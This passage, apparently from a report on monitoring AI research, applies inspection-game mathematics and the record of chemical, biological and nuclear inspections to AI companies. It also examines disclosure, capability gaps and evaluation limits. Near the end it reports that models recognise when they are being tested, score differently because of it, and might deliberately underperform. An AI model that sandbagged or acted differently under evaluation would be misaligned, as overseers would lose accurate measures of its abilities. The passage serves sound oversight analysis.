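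Daley argues that the result is a feedback loop. Fear of leaks makes the inspected side restrict its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of leaks. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder. Daley's evidence comes from nuclear history, and nobody has yet observed the full loop with AI, so the argument is more useful as a warning about design than as a forecast.

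Daley calls his remedy filterability. A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Such a system might include chips that can prove how they were used without revealing the details. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that the approach would hold up against a state.

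How well a filter would work for mixed research depends on the inspector's question. A filter could pass on a yes-or-no answer about whether any training run exceeded a certain size. But judging whether an experiment is hazardous usually requires someone to understand it. If a new training method is what makes a model dangerous, it may also be the company's most valuable secret, and a filter could not hide it without hiding what the inspector needs to see.

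Any inspection system will leave some doubt, and Daley argues that how much to accept is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often an underground test might pass for an earthquake, but neither number followed from their work. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Opponents of a ban had also stressed that a tester could muffle an explosion in a large cavern. This was true, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon. He proposes that the parties test evasion methods jointly before their positions harden, so that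 they base each new demand for access on measured results.

### An illustrative example

A hypothetical example illustrates how much doubt ordinary inspection might leave. A company runs 20,000 experiments in a quarter, and 20 of them are hazardous. An automatic screen of the descriptions and logs catches 90 percent of the hazardous experiments and flags 2 percent of the harmless ones.

Real flags = 0.90 × 20 = 18

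False flags = 0.02 × 19,980 ≈ 400

Share of flags that are real = 18 ÷ 418 ≈ 4.3 percent

Although the screen is good, about 96 percent of its alarms are false, because harmless experiments outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. Raising the catch rate to 100 percent would add only two real flags, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent would leave about 58 flags, nearly a third of them real. Even with its current false alarms, the screen reduces the number of experiments to inspect from 20,000 to 418. Inspectors who examined every flag and recognised only half of the hazardous experiments they saw would find about nine.

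Without a screen they would have to pick experiments at random. If N is the number of experiments, K the number of hazardous ones, n the number inspected and r the chance that an inspector recognises a hazardous experiment on seeing it, then approximately:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − r × n/N)^K

If inspectors examine 500 items with perfect recognition, their chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0.025)^20, or about 40 percent. If they recognise only half of what they see, the chance falls to about 22 percent. To reach 95 percent with perfect recognition, they would need n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) inspections, which is about 2,800, or 14 percent of everything the company does. With half recognition, they would need about 5,600.

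This kind of sampling works only against a fairly large programme. If only one experiment matters, 500 inspections have a 2.5 percent chance of including it. Inspectors could look at whole projects instead, since twenty related experiments reveal their purpose better than one does. But 500 experiments might cover only 25 of 1,000 projects, and if all the hazardous work is in one project, the chance of choosing it is still 2.5 percent.

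Repeated inspections raise the chance of catching a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for an auditor who checks m of n controls in each of c rounds and spots a fault in a checked control with probability d. The chance of catching a given fault is 1 − (1 − dm/n)^c. With 8 of 20 controls and d = 0.8, that is 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three. By the same reasoning, a 22 percent chance of detection each quarter becomes about 63 percent over a year, provided the hazardous work continues at the same rate. A year may be too long, though, because, as Daley points out, finding a prohibited run after the company has trained and copied the model still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

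### When the company chooses where to hide

So far we have assumed that nobody moves the hazardous experiments to keep an inspector from finding them. That assumption fits work that a team failed to report, but a company that wants to hide something will study the inspection method first.

Mathematicians have studied this situation since the 1960s as "inspection games." *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents it as an extension of statistical testing in which the party being tested has its own interests. In the example, if the company learns to make hazardous experiments look ordinary, the screen flags them only 2 percent of the time, as often as harmless ones. Reviewing the flagged experiments is then no better than reviewing a random sample of 400. If reviewers recognize half of the hazardous experiments they examine, the chance of finding any drops from near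 certainty to about 18 percent.

The same thinking applies to where inspectors go. Suppose they can visit either a research laboratory, where they would recognise hazardous work 90 percent of the time, or a product team, where so much looks alike that they would recognise it 30 percent of the time. If they always visit the laboratory, the company puts the work in the product team and they never find it. Their best plan is to choose at random, with odds that leave the company no better hiding place:

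0.9 × chance of visiting the laboratory = 0.3 × chance of visiting the product team

Inspectors should therefore visit the product team three times out of four, which gives a 22.5 percent chance of detection wherever the work is. They should spend most of their time where they are worst at finding the work, because the company would otherwise move it there. This is a reason to look well beyond the teams with "cyber" or "biology" in their names when inspecting an AI developer.

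### Deterrence with imperfect detection

A 22 percent chance sounds poor, but it may be enough to stop a company from trying. In the compliance model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a firm obeys if

k < ρ(F + L)

where k is what obeying costs, ρ is the chance of detection, F is the penalty, and L can stand for other losses that follow from being caught, such as customers who leave. If giving up a hazardous project would cost a company $100 million, a 22 percent chance of detection deters it once getting caught would cost more than about $450 million. At 40 percent, $250 million is enough.

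It helps if inspectors commit in advance to the odds of a visit. Without a commitment, a company that always obeyed would give inspectors a reason to save money by staying home, which would then give the company a reason to cheat. Theory predicts that inspectors will visit some of the time and the company will cheat some of the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the mathematician Michael Maschler's result that an inspector who announces binding odds, but keeps the exact timing secret, can get full compliance with practically the same odds as before, as long as inspections remain. That last condition matters because a company that can count down a fixed quota of inspections knows when it can safely cheat. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), if inspectors keep even the odds secret, only the company's belief about them deters it, and that belief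 may be too low.

The formula also seems to allow very rare inspections if the penalty is enormous. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that an auditor who suffers nothing from false accusations would drift towards that combination. In the example, 400 of the 418 flags are false, so penalties based on flags alone would fall mainly on harmless work. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the mathematics of verification, notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that in practice the inspected party obeys in the vast majority of cases. A flag should therefore start an investigation, and the investigation has to be good enough to justify a large penalty.

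*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about states. If each state would rather hold back than race as long as the others hold back too, then verification only has to reassure them and can be far from perfect. Companies are less likely to have this preference. A developer whose competitors are holding back has more to gain from going ahead, so it probably needs the threat of a penalty as well as reassurance.

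Deterrence works only on people who know what they are doing, so it cannot prevent a capability that nobody planned or noticed. A heavy penalty for having such a capability could even give the company a reason not to test for it. Penalties for failing to test, or to report the result, avoid that problem.

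## What inspection of other sciences has shown

Inspectors have been looking for weapons work inside ordinary science for decades, so the theory can be tested against their record. That record is fullest for chemistry, because chemical inspectors visit commercial factories, most of which have nothing to do with weapons.

### Routine visits to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets industry make dual-use chemicals, which it sorts into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers poisons with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The treaty also covers thousands of plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

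Companies report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In Britain, about 350 organisations, including universities, report each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). A plant making ordinary organic chemicals must report once it produces more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which many chemical weapons also contain.

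Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared sites. They had made 4,891 industry visits by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The table shows how they divided their effort in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The last column is the number of sites divided by the number of visits.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Visits in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate |
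|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industry visits a year. It made 200 in 2025, in 39 countries, and planned 210 for 2026. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent even that many visits.

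The visits mostly turn up bad paperwork. In 2024 inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 they recommended adding information to the declarations. Three visits were to plants listed only because of a declaration error. Trade records are worse. Exporting and importing countries both declare large shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and their figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 shipments above the reporting threshold. Most of those mismatches are presumably innocent, so a mismatch alone is poor evidence of cheating. An oversight body that compared a cloud provider's account of a developer's computing with the developer's own should expect similar mismatches.

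The clean results are hard to interpret, because inspectors would get them either if the chemical industry were honest or if cheats kept their work away from declared plants. Even if the inspections never catch anybody, they have some value because they make it riskier to use a declared plant for weapons.

Inspectors could adapt the practice of grading sites by hazard to AI companies fairly easily, visiting the few most worrying projects often and everything else occasionally. Defining the grades would be harder. Chemists can list dangerous substances and weigh them, but the closest equivalent measure in AI is compute, and many important experiments would use too little of it to reach any practical threshold.

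### Hiding trade secrets from the inspector

Chemical companies accepted inspection partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them hide what an inspector does not need to see. Negotiators called this managed access. During the treaty's most intrusive inspections, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden part is not being used to violate the treaty.

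Several of these rules would work in an AI company with little change. An inspector could pick projects at random while the company kept the rest closed, or a single trusted reviewer could read the most sensitive code. The limit on sampling is the hardest to copy. A chemist's instrument can compare a sample with a library of banned substances and report only a match, so the chemical company's recipe stays private. Nobody has a comparable library of hazardous AI experiments, and even if one existed, it would not include a new training method.

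### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters knew that routine visits would miss undeclared sites, so they added the challenge inspection. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested an inspection. The usual explanations are political. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, the accused may retaliate with a challenge of its own, and an inspection that finds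 nothing will seem to clear a state that has hidden its violations well. States have preferred to ask the OPCW for improvised missions, which it has carried out in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere.

The inspectorate has no authority to open such cases on its own initiative. Sudan is the current example. The United States concluded in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons, and two American newspapers published further evidence in September 2026. According to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), the director-general told members in November that nobody had yet given the inspectorate detailed information.

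The right to call for a surprise inspection may deter some cheats even if nobody uses it, though there is no way to measure how many. For AI companies, it seems to matter who holds that right. If an AI treaty gave it only to governments, they would probably hesitate to use it for the same reasons. An inspectorate required to make a fixed number of surprise visits each year, to sites chosen at random, could inspect a site without accusing anyone.

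### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped remove and destroy. By January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but they could never verify that the declaration was complete.

Inspectors found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration by comparing the government's statements with each other and with what they saw. Under questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times by the end of 2024, adding a production plant, four weapons research facilities and work on six more warfare agents. But the inspectors could resolve only seven of the 26 problems they had raised.

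Inspections of Syria's weapons research centre are the nearest parallel to inspecting an AI laboratory. The OPCW's members ordered visits to two of the centre's sites twice a year, with "full and unfettered access" to every room. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, and in September 2022 they found a dual-use chemical whose origin and use they could not establish. When they asked about both during the eleventh round of visits in November 2024, Syria gave them no new information, so despite their access they still had no account of the research behind the chemicals.

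After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages of documents, and weapons experts who had worked for the old regime agreed to interviews. The inspectorate now suspects that over 100 sites beyond the 26 declared may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria declared another production plant the following month.

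Even helpful hosts can lose evidence. In August 2025 former experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the visit until late January 2026, by which time the cylinders had reportedly gone to a scrapyard, although the inspectors had asked the authorities to keep them in place. Computer records can be lost much faster than cylinders, so an AI company would need a duty to preserve its records as soon as an inspector asked about them, and preferably long before.

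### A weapons programme inside a civilian agency

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, while expanding its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which was founded in the early 1970s and employed tens of thousands of people. Officially, it was a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. It did make medical products, and its scientists had ordinary reasons to grow dangerous microbes.

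The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so outsiders relied on intelligence and accidents to detect violations. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted military responsibility only in 1992.

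Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the organisation when he defected to Britain in 1989. He described a programme far larger than Western governments had thought. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, came to the United States in 1992, confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it.

In January 1991, between the two defections, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites, including large laboratories at Obolensk and Koltsovo. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and insisted that the work was defensive. The visitors still saw production equipment and test chambers that made little sense for vaccines, and left convinced that the programme was offensive. They recognised what they were seeing largely because Pasechnik had told them what to expect, and without his account they might have taken the sites for those of an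 unusually well-equipped drug company.

Biopreparat shows that an organisation that also does legitimate work can hide hazardous work for well over a decade, and that one informed person can expose it. Syria's former weapons experts helped inspectors in the same way at Aleppo. An inspector at an AI company would also get more from a visit after talking to somebody who knew the projects.

### Why the biological treaty still has no inspectors

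From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain sites, accept visits to those sites and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A firm's production strain may be its most valuable secret, and a visitor who carried away a few living cells on a swab could grow the strain elsewhere. The companies also feared that a mistaken accusation of making weapons would ruin a firm's reputation even if inspectors later withdrew it. These fears came partly from experience, because Russian teams had toured Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate agreement and Pfizer had disliked the visits.

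Supporters of the protocol replied that the draft provided for managed access and gave companies considerable control over what visitors saw. Trial visits in several countries had suggested that a plant could show that its work was legitimate without revealing its secrets. Chemical companies were already being inspected, and drug companies regularly opened their factories to health regulators. The comparison with health regulators is weaker than it sounds, because a health regulator works for one government, which can prosecute an inspector who leaks.

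The US government's second objection was that the visits would not catch a determined cheat. The two objections are hard to address together, because most changes that would protect companies better would also make cheating easier. Coe and Vaynman describe this tradeoff between transparency and security, and the American negotiators concluded that no workable compromise existed for biology. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby still think an effective treaty would need declarations, visits and inspections like those in chemistry, but they doubt that members will agree on them soon.

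The drug companies' objection applies closely to AI developers, because a trained model is a file. Anyone who copies the file has the whole model, much as a rival who gets a few cells has the whole strain. Unlike drug factories, AI companies can protect themselves by having inspectors examine a model on the company's own machines, with no way to copy anything out, but the inspectors then have to trust those machines.

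### Declaring research and reading papers

At first, nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted declared uranium and plutonium at declared sites to make sure none went missing. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research site the agency had visited regularly. On those visits, inspectors had checked the declared material but had no right to enter other buildings.

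The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states report on research as well as nuclear material. A state that accepts it must describe its government-backed research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, including work that uses no nuclear material and takes place outside nuclear facilities, and its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The requirement for private research is less strict and covers less of the work. Basic science is exempt.

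In 2004, as it prepared its first declaration under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, South Korea's government told the agency that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium four years earlier, some of it to near weapons grade. The government said it had not authorised the work. Having to ask its own institutes about their research seems to have revealed an experiment too small for anyone to notice from outside. An AI company that had to compile a yearly list of hazardous projects might likewise discover research it did not know about.

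The IAEA also systematically collects open scientific literature and compares it with what states declare. Scher thinks an inspectorate could easily adapt this to published AI research. The practice has worked at least once. In 2004 the IAEA noticed publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority that pointed to experiments Egypt had not reported. Inspectors followed up, and Egypt acknowledged small-scale work with uranium and thorium. The agency criticised the failure to report but found no weapons programme. The scientists had published openly, which suggests that nobody was hiding the work and that reading papers is best for finding experiments that people forgot to declare.

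Missing papers can be informative too. Georgy Flyorov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. While serving in the air force in early 1942, he looked through foreign journals in a university library for reactions to his discovery. He found no papers on nuclear fission at all, and the leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin in April to say so.

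Flyorov was right that secrecy explained the missing papers. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding sensitive papers in 1940, through a committee that worked with the journals. But he could infer from their silence only that a secret project existed, not its methods or progress. Soviet spies in Britain had already sent home better information, and historians disagree about how much his letter mattered. His inference also depended on physicists having published freely until they suddenly stopped. An AI company that stops publishing on a subject may just be protecting a commercial advantage.

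### Asking cryptographers to wait

Governments can try to control the results of research instead of looking for the research itself, and the United States has strong legal powers to do so. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret by default, even if a private citizen thought of it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block patent applications that could harm national security.

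In the 1970s, academic researchers began inventing strong codes. Until then, this work had been done largely by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. In 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break arms export rules. The next year, the government put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one by a university professor, and lifted both after a public outcry.

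The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. George Davida, the professor whose invention had received a secrecy order, served on the group and dissented.

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers was less disruptive than critics had feared, but it also fell short of the agency's hopes. Some researchers submitted papers, and the NSA objected to only a few. Others ignored the process, and foreign researchers had no reason to take part. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Outside reviewers already had copies, and one copy reached the activist John Gilmore,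 who posted it on the internet.

Compulsory secrecy did not work much better once an idea was public. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer had pieced together largely from public sources. It dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. In early 1987 the government imposed a secrecy order on a method that three Israeli researchers had applied to patent in the United States. They had already presented it at conferences abroad, and the government withdrew the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

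Pre-publication review can detect only research that somebody wants to publish, so it would not have revealed Biopreparat's secret work. It could give an oversight body early notice of what AI researchers were about to release, and perhaps a chance to ask for a delay.

### What inspectors would lack in an AI company

Nuclear and chemical inspectorates both depend on tracking physical materials. A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count. Chemical weapons need ingredients that somebody has to buy or produce. AI research needs no controlled material, and a single server of ordinary AI chips is enough for many important experiments.

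Physical materials also leave traces. Samples from buried barrels in Syria still showed a chemical warfare agent long after the country's chemical weapons programme had passed its peak. A finished computer experiment leaves only records, which the company holds and could alter or delete.

Destruction also gives inspectors less assurance in AI than in chemical weapons. The OPCW watched states destroy 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and anyone who wanted to replace them would have needed a factory. An inspector could watch a company delete a dangerous model without knowing whether another copy existed. A research method is even harder to destroy because its inventors will remember it.

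The number of potential witnesses may also shrink. Defectors and former staff supplied the best evidence on Biopreparat and Syria, and many people knew something about each programme. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which is still plenty of potential witnesses. But if AI systems take over most of the research, a hazardous project might need only a handful of people. According to Scher, though, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human scientists.

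## What papers, products and released models reveal

An AI company holds nearly all the records of its own research, but anyone can study its published papers, its hiring and its products. This is the only kind of monitoring that doesn't require the company's permission.

A monitor would probably start with the names on a company's past papers, which show who works on what. If several of those researchers turn to a new subject, the company's priorities have probably changed. Job advertisements can reveal the same change earlier, because a company has to hire before it has results. Patent applications reveal it later, since patent offices normally keep them secret for 18 months. Release notes describe a product's new capabilities, and customers soon find out whether the descriptions are accurate.

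A lack of publications can also be informative, as Flyorov found in 1942. The hardest clue to interpret is a product that works better than the published methods explain. OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Almost all the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. An outsider might have wrongly guessed that the company had discovered a much better way to do pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI published its pretraining figures in November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they hardly differ between the two models.

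Leaks sometimes help monitors. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. But Scher expects public sources to mainly catch people who are not hiding their work, such as researchers who publish forbidden results because they believe in them.

Researchers submit tens of thousands of papers a month to arXiv, the server where much AI research first appears. If the total were 40,000, or about 1,300 a day across every science the server covers, an automatic screen that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would raise about 13 false alarms a day, which a small team could handle. The bigger risk is that a team watching only arXiv would miss important results, because companies now announce some of their most revealing ones on their own websites.

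### How much the companies disclose

Since 2023, a team led from Stanford has graded AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, including how they obtained their training data and how customers use their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle, which Wan and colleagues take to mean that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

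Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed its questions, made several of them stricter, and added companies it had not graded before. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points in a year and OpenAI lost 14. They had been the most open of the six companies the index has covered from the start.

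Companies disclose less about training data and training compute than about most other subjects. Without this information, it is hard for a monitor to judge whether a model is better than its maker's declared work can explain. Training code would help, but developers rarely share it, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's yearly survey of the field.

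Several companies have also limited or delayed particular publications. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. That spring Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety document, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Until Google published those results, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities. In March 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find no training-data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although EU law requires them and much smaller developers had written them (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026).

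Companies have also become more open, at least on subjects they choose. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models were leading 26 percent of its AI research and development and taking some part in over 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anyone monitoring automated AI research would want these figures, but outsiders cannot recalculate them.

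### Why a company keeps quiet

A company may keep quiet to protect its business, to protect the public, or to hide something it should have reported. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

Pretraining figures are an example of commercial secrecy. AI companies usually guard them closely, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out. When OpenAI published its own, it acknowledged that competitors would learn from them. In the German wiki case, by contrast, employees alleged that executives had pressed them to keep an incident quiet. Before Reuters published the story, an outsider would have seen nothing in either case.

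The clearest example of secrecy for safety came in December 2026. On 2 December three US government cybersecurity bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography, and nine technology companies supported the government's call to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers (FORSMILE, *今週のAIニュース9選*, 2026). Mowshowitz wrote in response in *AI #197* that something big was going on, though it wasn't clear what. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic explained that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

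The companies did not publish which systems are affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They did tell the US government promptly and consult it about what to disclose, and they publicly admitted that they were holding information back. These steps are good signs that the motive was safety, since a company trying to hide something would avoid all of them. But the public still has to trust the companies and the government that there is no immediate threat, because outsiders cannot check this, as FORSMILE observes.

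Other cases are ambiguous. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow the research down. Mowshowitz describes the redactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The removed material could contain trade secrets, hazardous details or both. METR, an outside organization, has seen it.

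### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

Outsiders rarely get such good evidence about a model they cannot use. Most claims about an internal model depend on trusting the company's tests, but whether a proof is correct does not depend on who wrote it. Outsiders learned of a capability from the manuscripts before they could use the model, as they had from the results that made headlines in May.

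The manuscripts are much weaker evidence about anything else. Someone who read only them would have seen the successes and none of the failures. A proof also can't show how a company trained a model, how much compute it used, or whether the model can also break into computers.

Some of that information came later. On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a pretraining score for the model with which its mathematical breakthroughs began. He added that OpenAI had also seen transformative cybersecurity abilities at about this level. The admission about cryptography came two weeks later. Because OpenAI is withholding the dates, outsiders cannot tell whether it already knew of the weaknesses when it posted the manuscripts, or whether the same model found them.

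A monitor reading the manuscripts in October would have had good reason to ask about codebreaking, because cryptography depends on mathematical problems being hard to solve. But only somebody with access to the model or its developers could have answered the question.

### Gains that declared work does not explain

Outsiders can also test the models themselves. Scher proposes this as a check on an international halt to AI research. During a halt, a model clearly better than its predecessor would show that someone had continued the research. Without a halt, the developer would first have to declare its compute, data and methods so that an evaluator could predict how capable the resulting model should be. A model that did much better than predicted would justify an investigation.

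OpenAI's pretraining figures show what such a gap might look like. They use log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to the mathematics model's 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

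An evaluator who saw that bend in the line should ask what had changed. OpenAI says most of the acceleration came from long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part from automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Outsiders cannot check how much each contributed. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

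More fundamentally, evaluators can test only the models they can access. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear once METR added models that Anthropic used internally.

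Researchers also have no reliable way to calculate a model's abilities from what went into it, as Scher points out. Pachocki, who had the best data available on OpenAI's models, writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. If the developer cannot say what a declared training run should produce, an evaluator can hardly claim that the run doesn't explain the result. A surprising score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it isn't proof by itself.

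### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test scores harder to trust. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness increases with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More capable models are better at noticing artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a new model may recognise a test that seemed realistic to its predecessor. Even a simulation based on real conversations can seem artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

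Awareness of being tested can make a model's results misleadingly good or bad. Infobae describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and in 5 to 24 percent of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

This is probably because they misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 percent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, so that the warning itself might be a trick, it succeeded only 23 percent of the time. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones. For an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, a correct guess is more worrying, because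 the model might then deliberately do badly.

### How tests fall behind

Even without evaluation awareness, tests can lose track of improving models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this mathematically. They put danger on a single scale, which in their examples runs from 0 to 10, and treat the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. They assume that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can only be too low. If r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u, and a model has reached level y, the chance of missing that it has crossed a threshold y* is:

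Chance of missing = exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the model has reached 10. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8 percent. If the evaluators couldn't afford to build tests for the worst dangers, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41 percent. If regulators had also set the threshold at 8, where the tests are weak, they would miss the crossing 82 percent of the time, no matter how good the tests for lesser dangers were.

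In the model, competition makes this worse. Developers spend heavily on tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests remain accurate for a while, then the estimate suddenly falls far behind, just when its good record has led everyone to trust it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current level of danger and tests for much more severe dangers. Their numbers are illustrative, and they concede that it is hard to work out how sensitive any real test is. The warning still seems sound, because the early results would not show that later tests were missing.

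### A common yardstick

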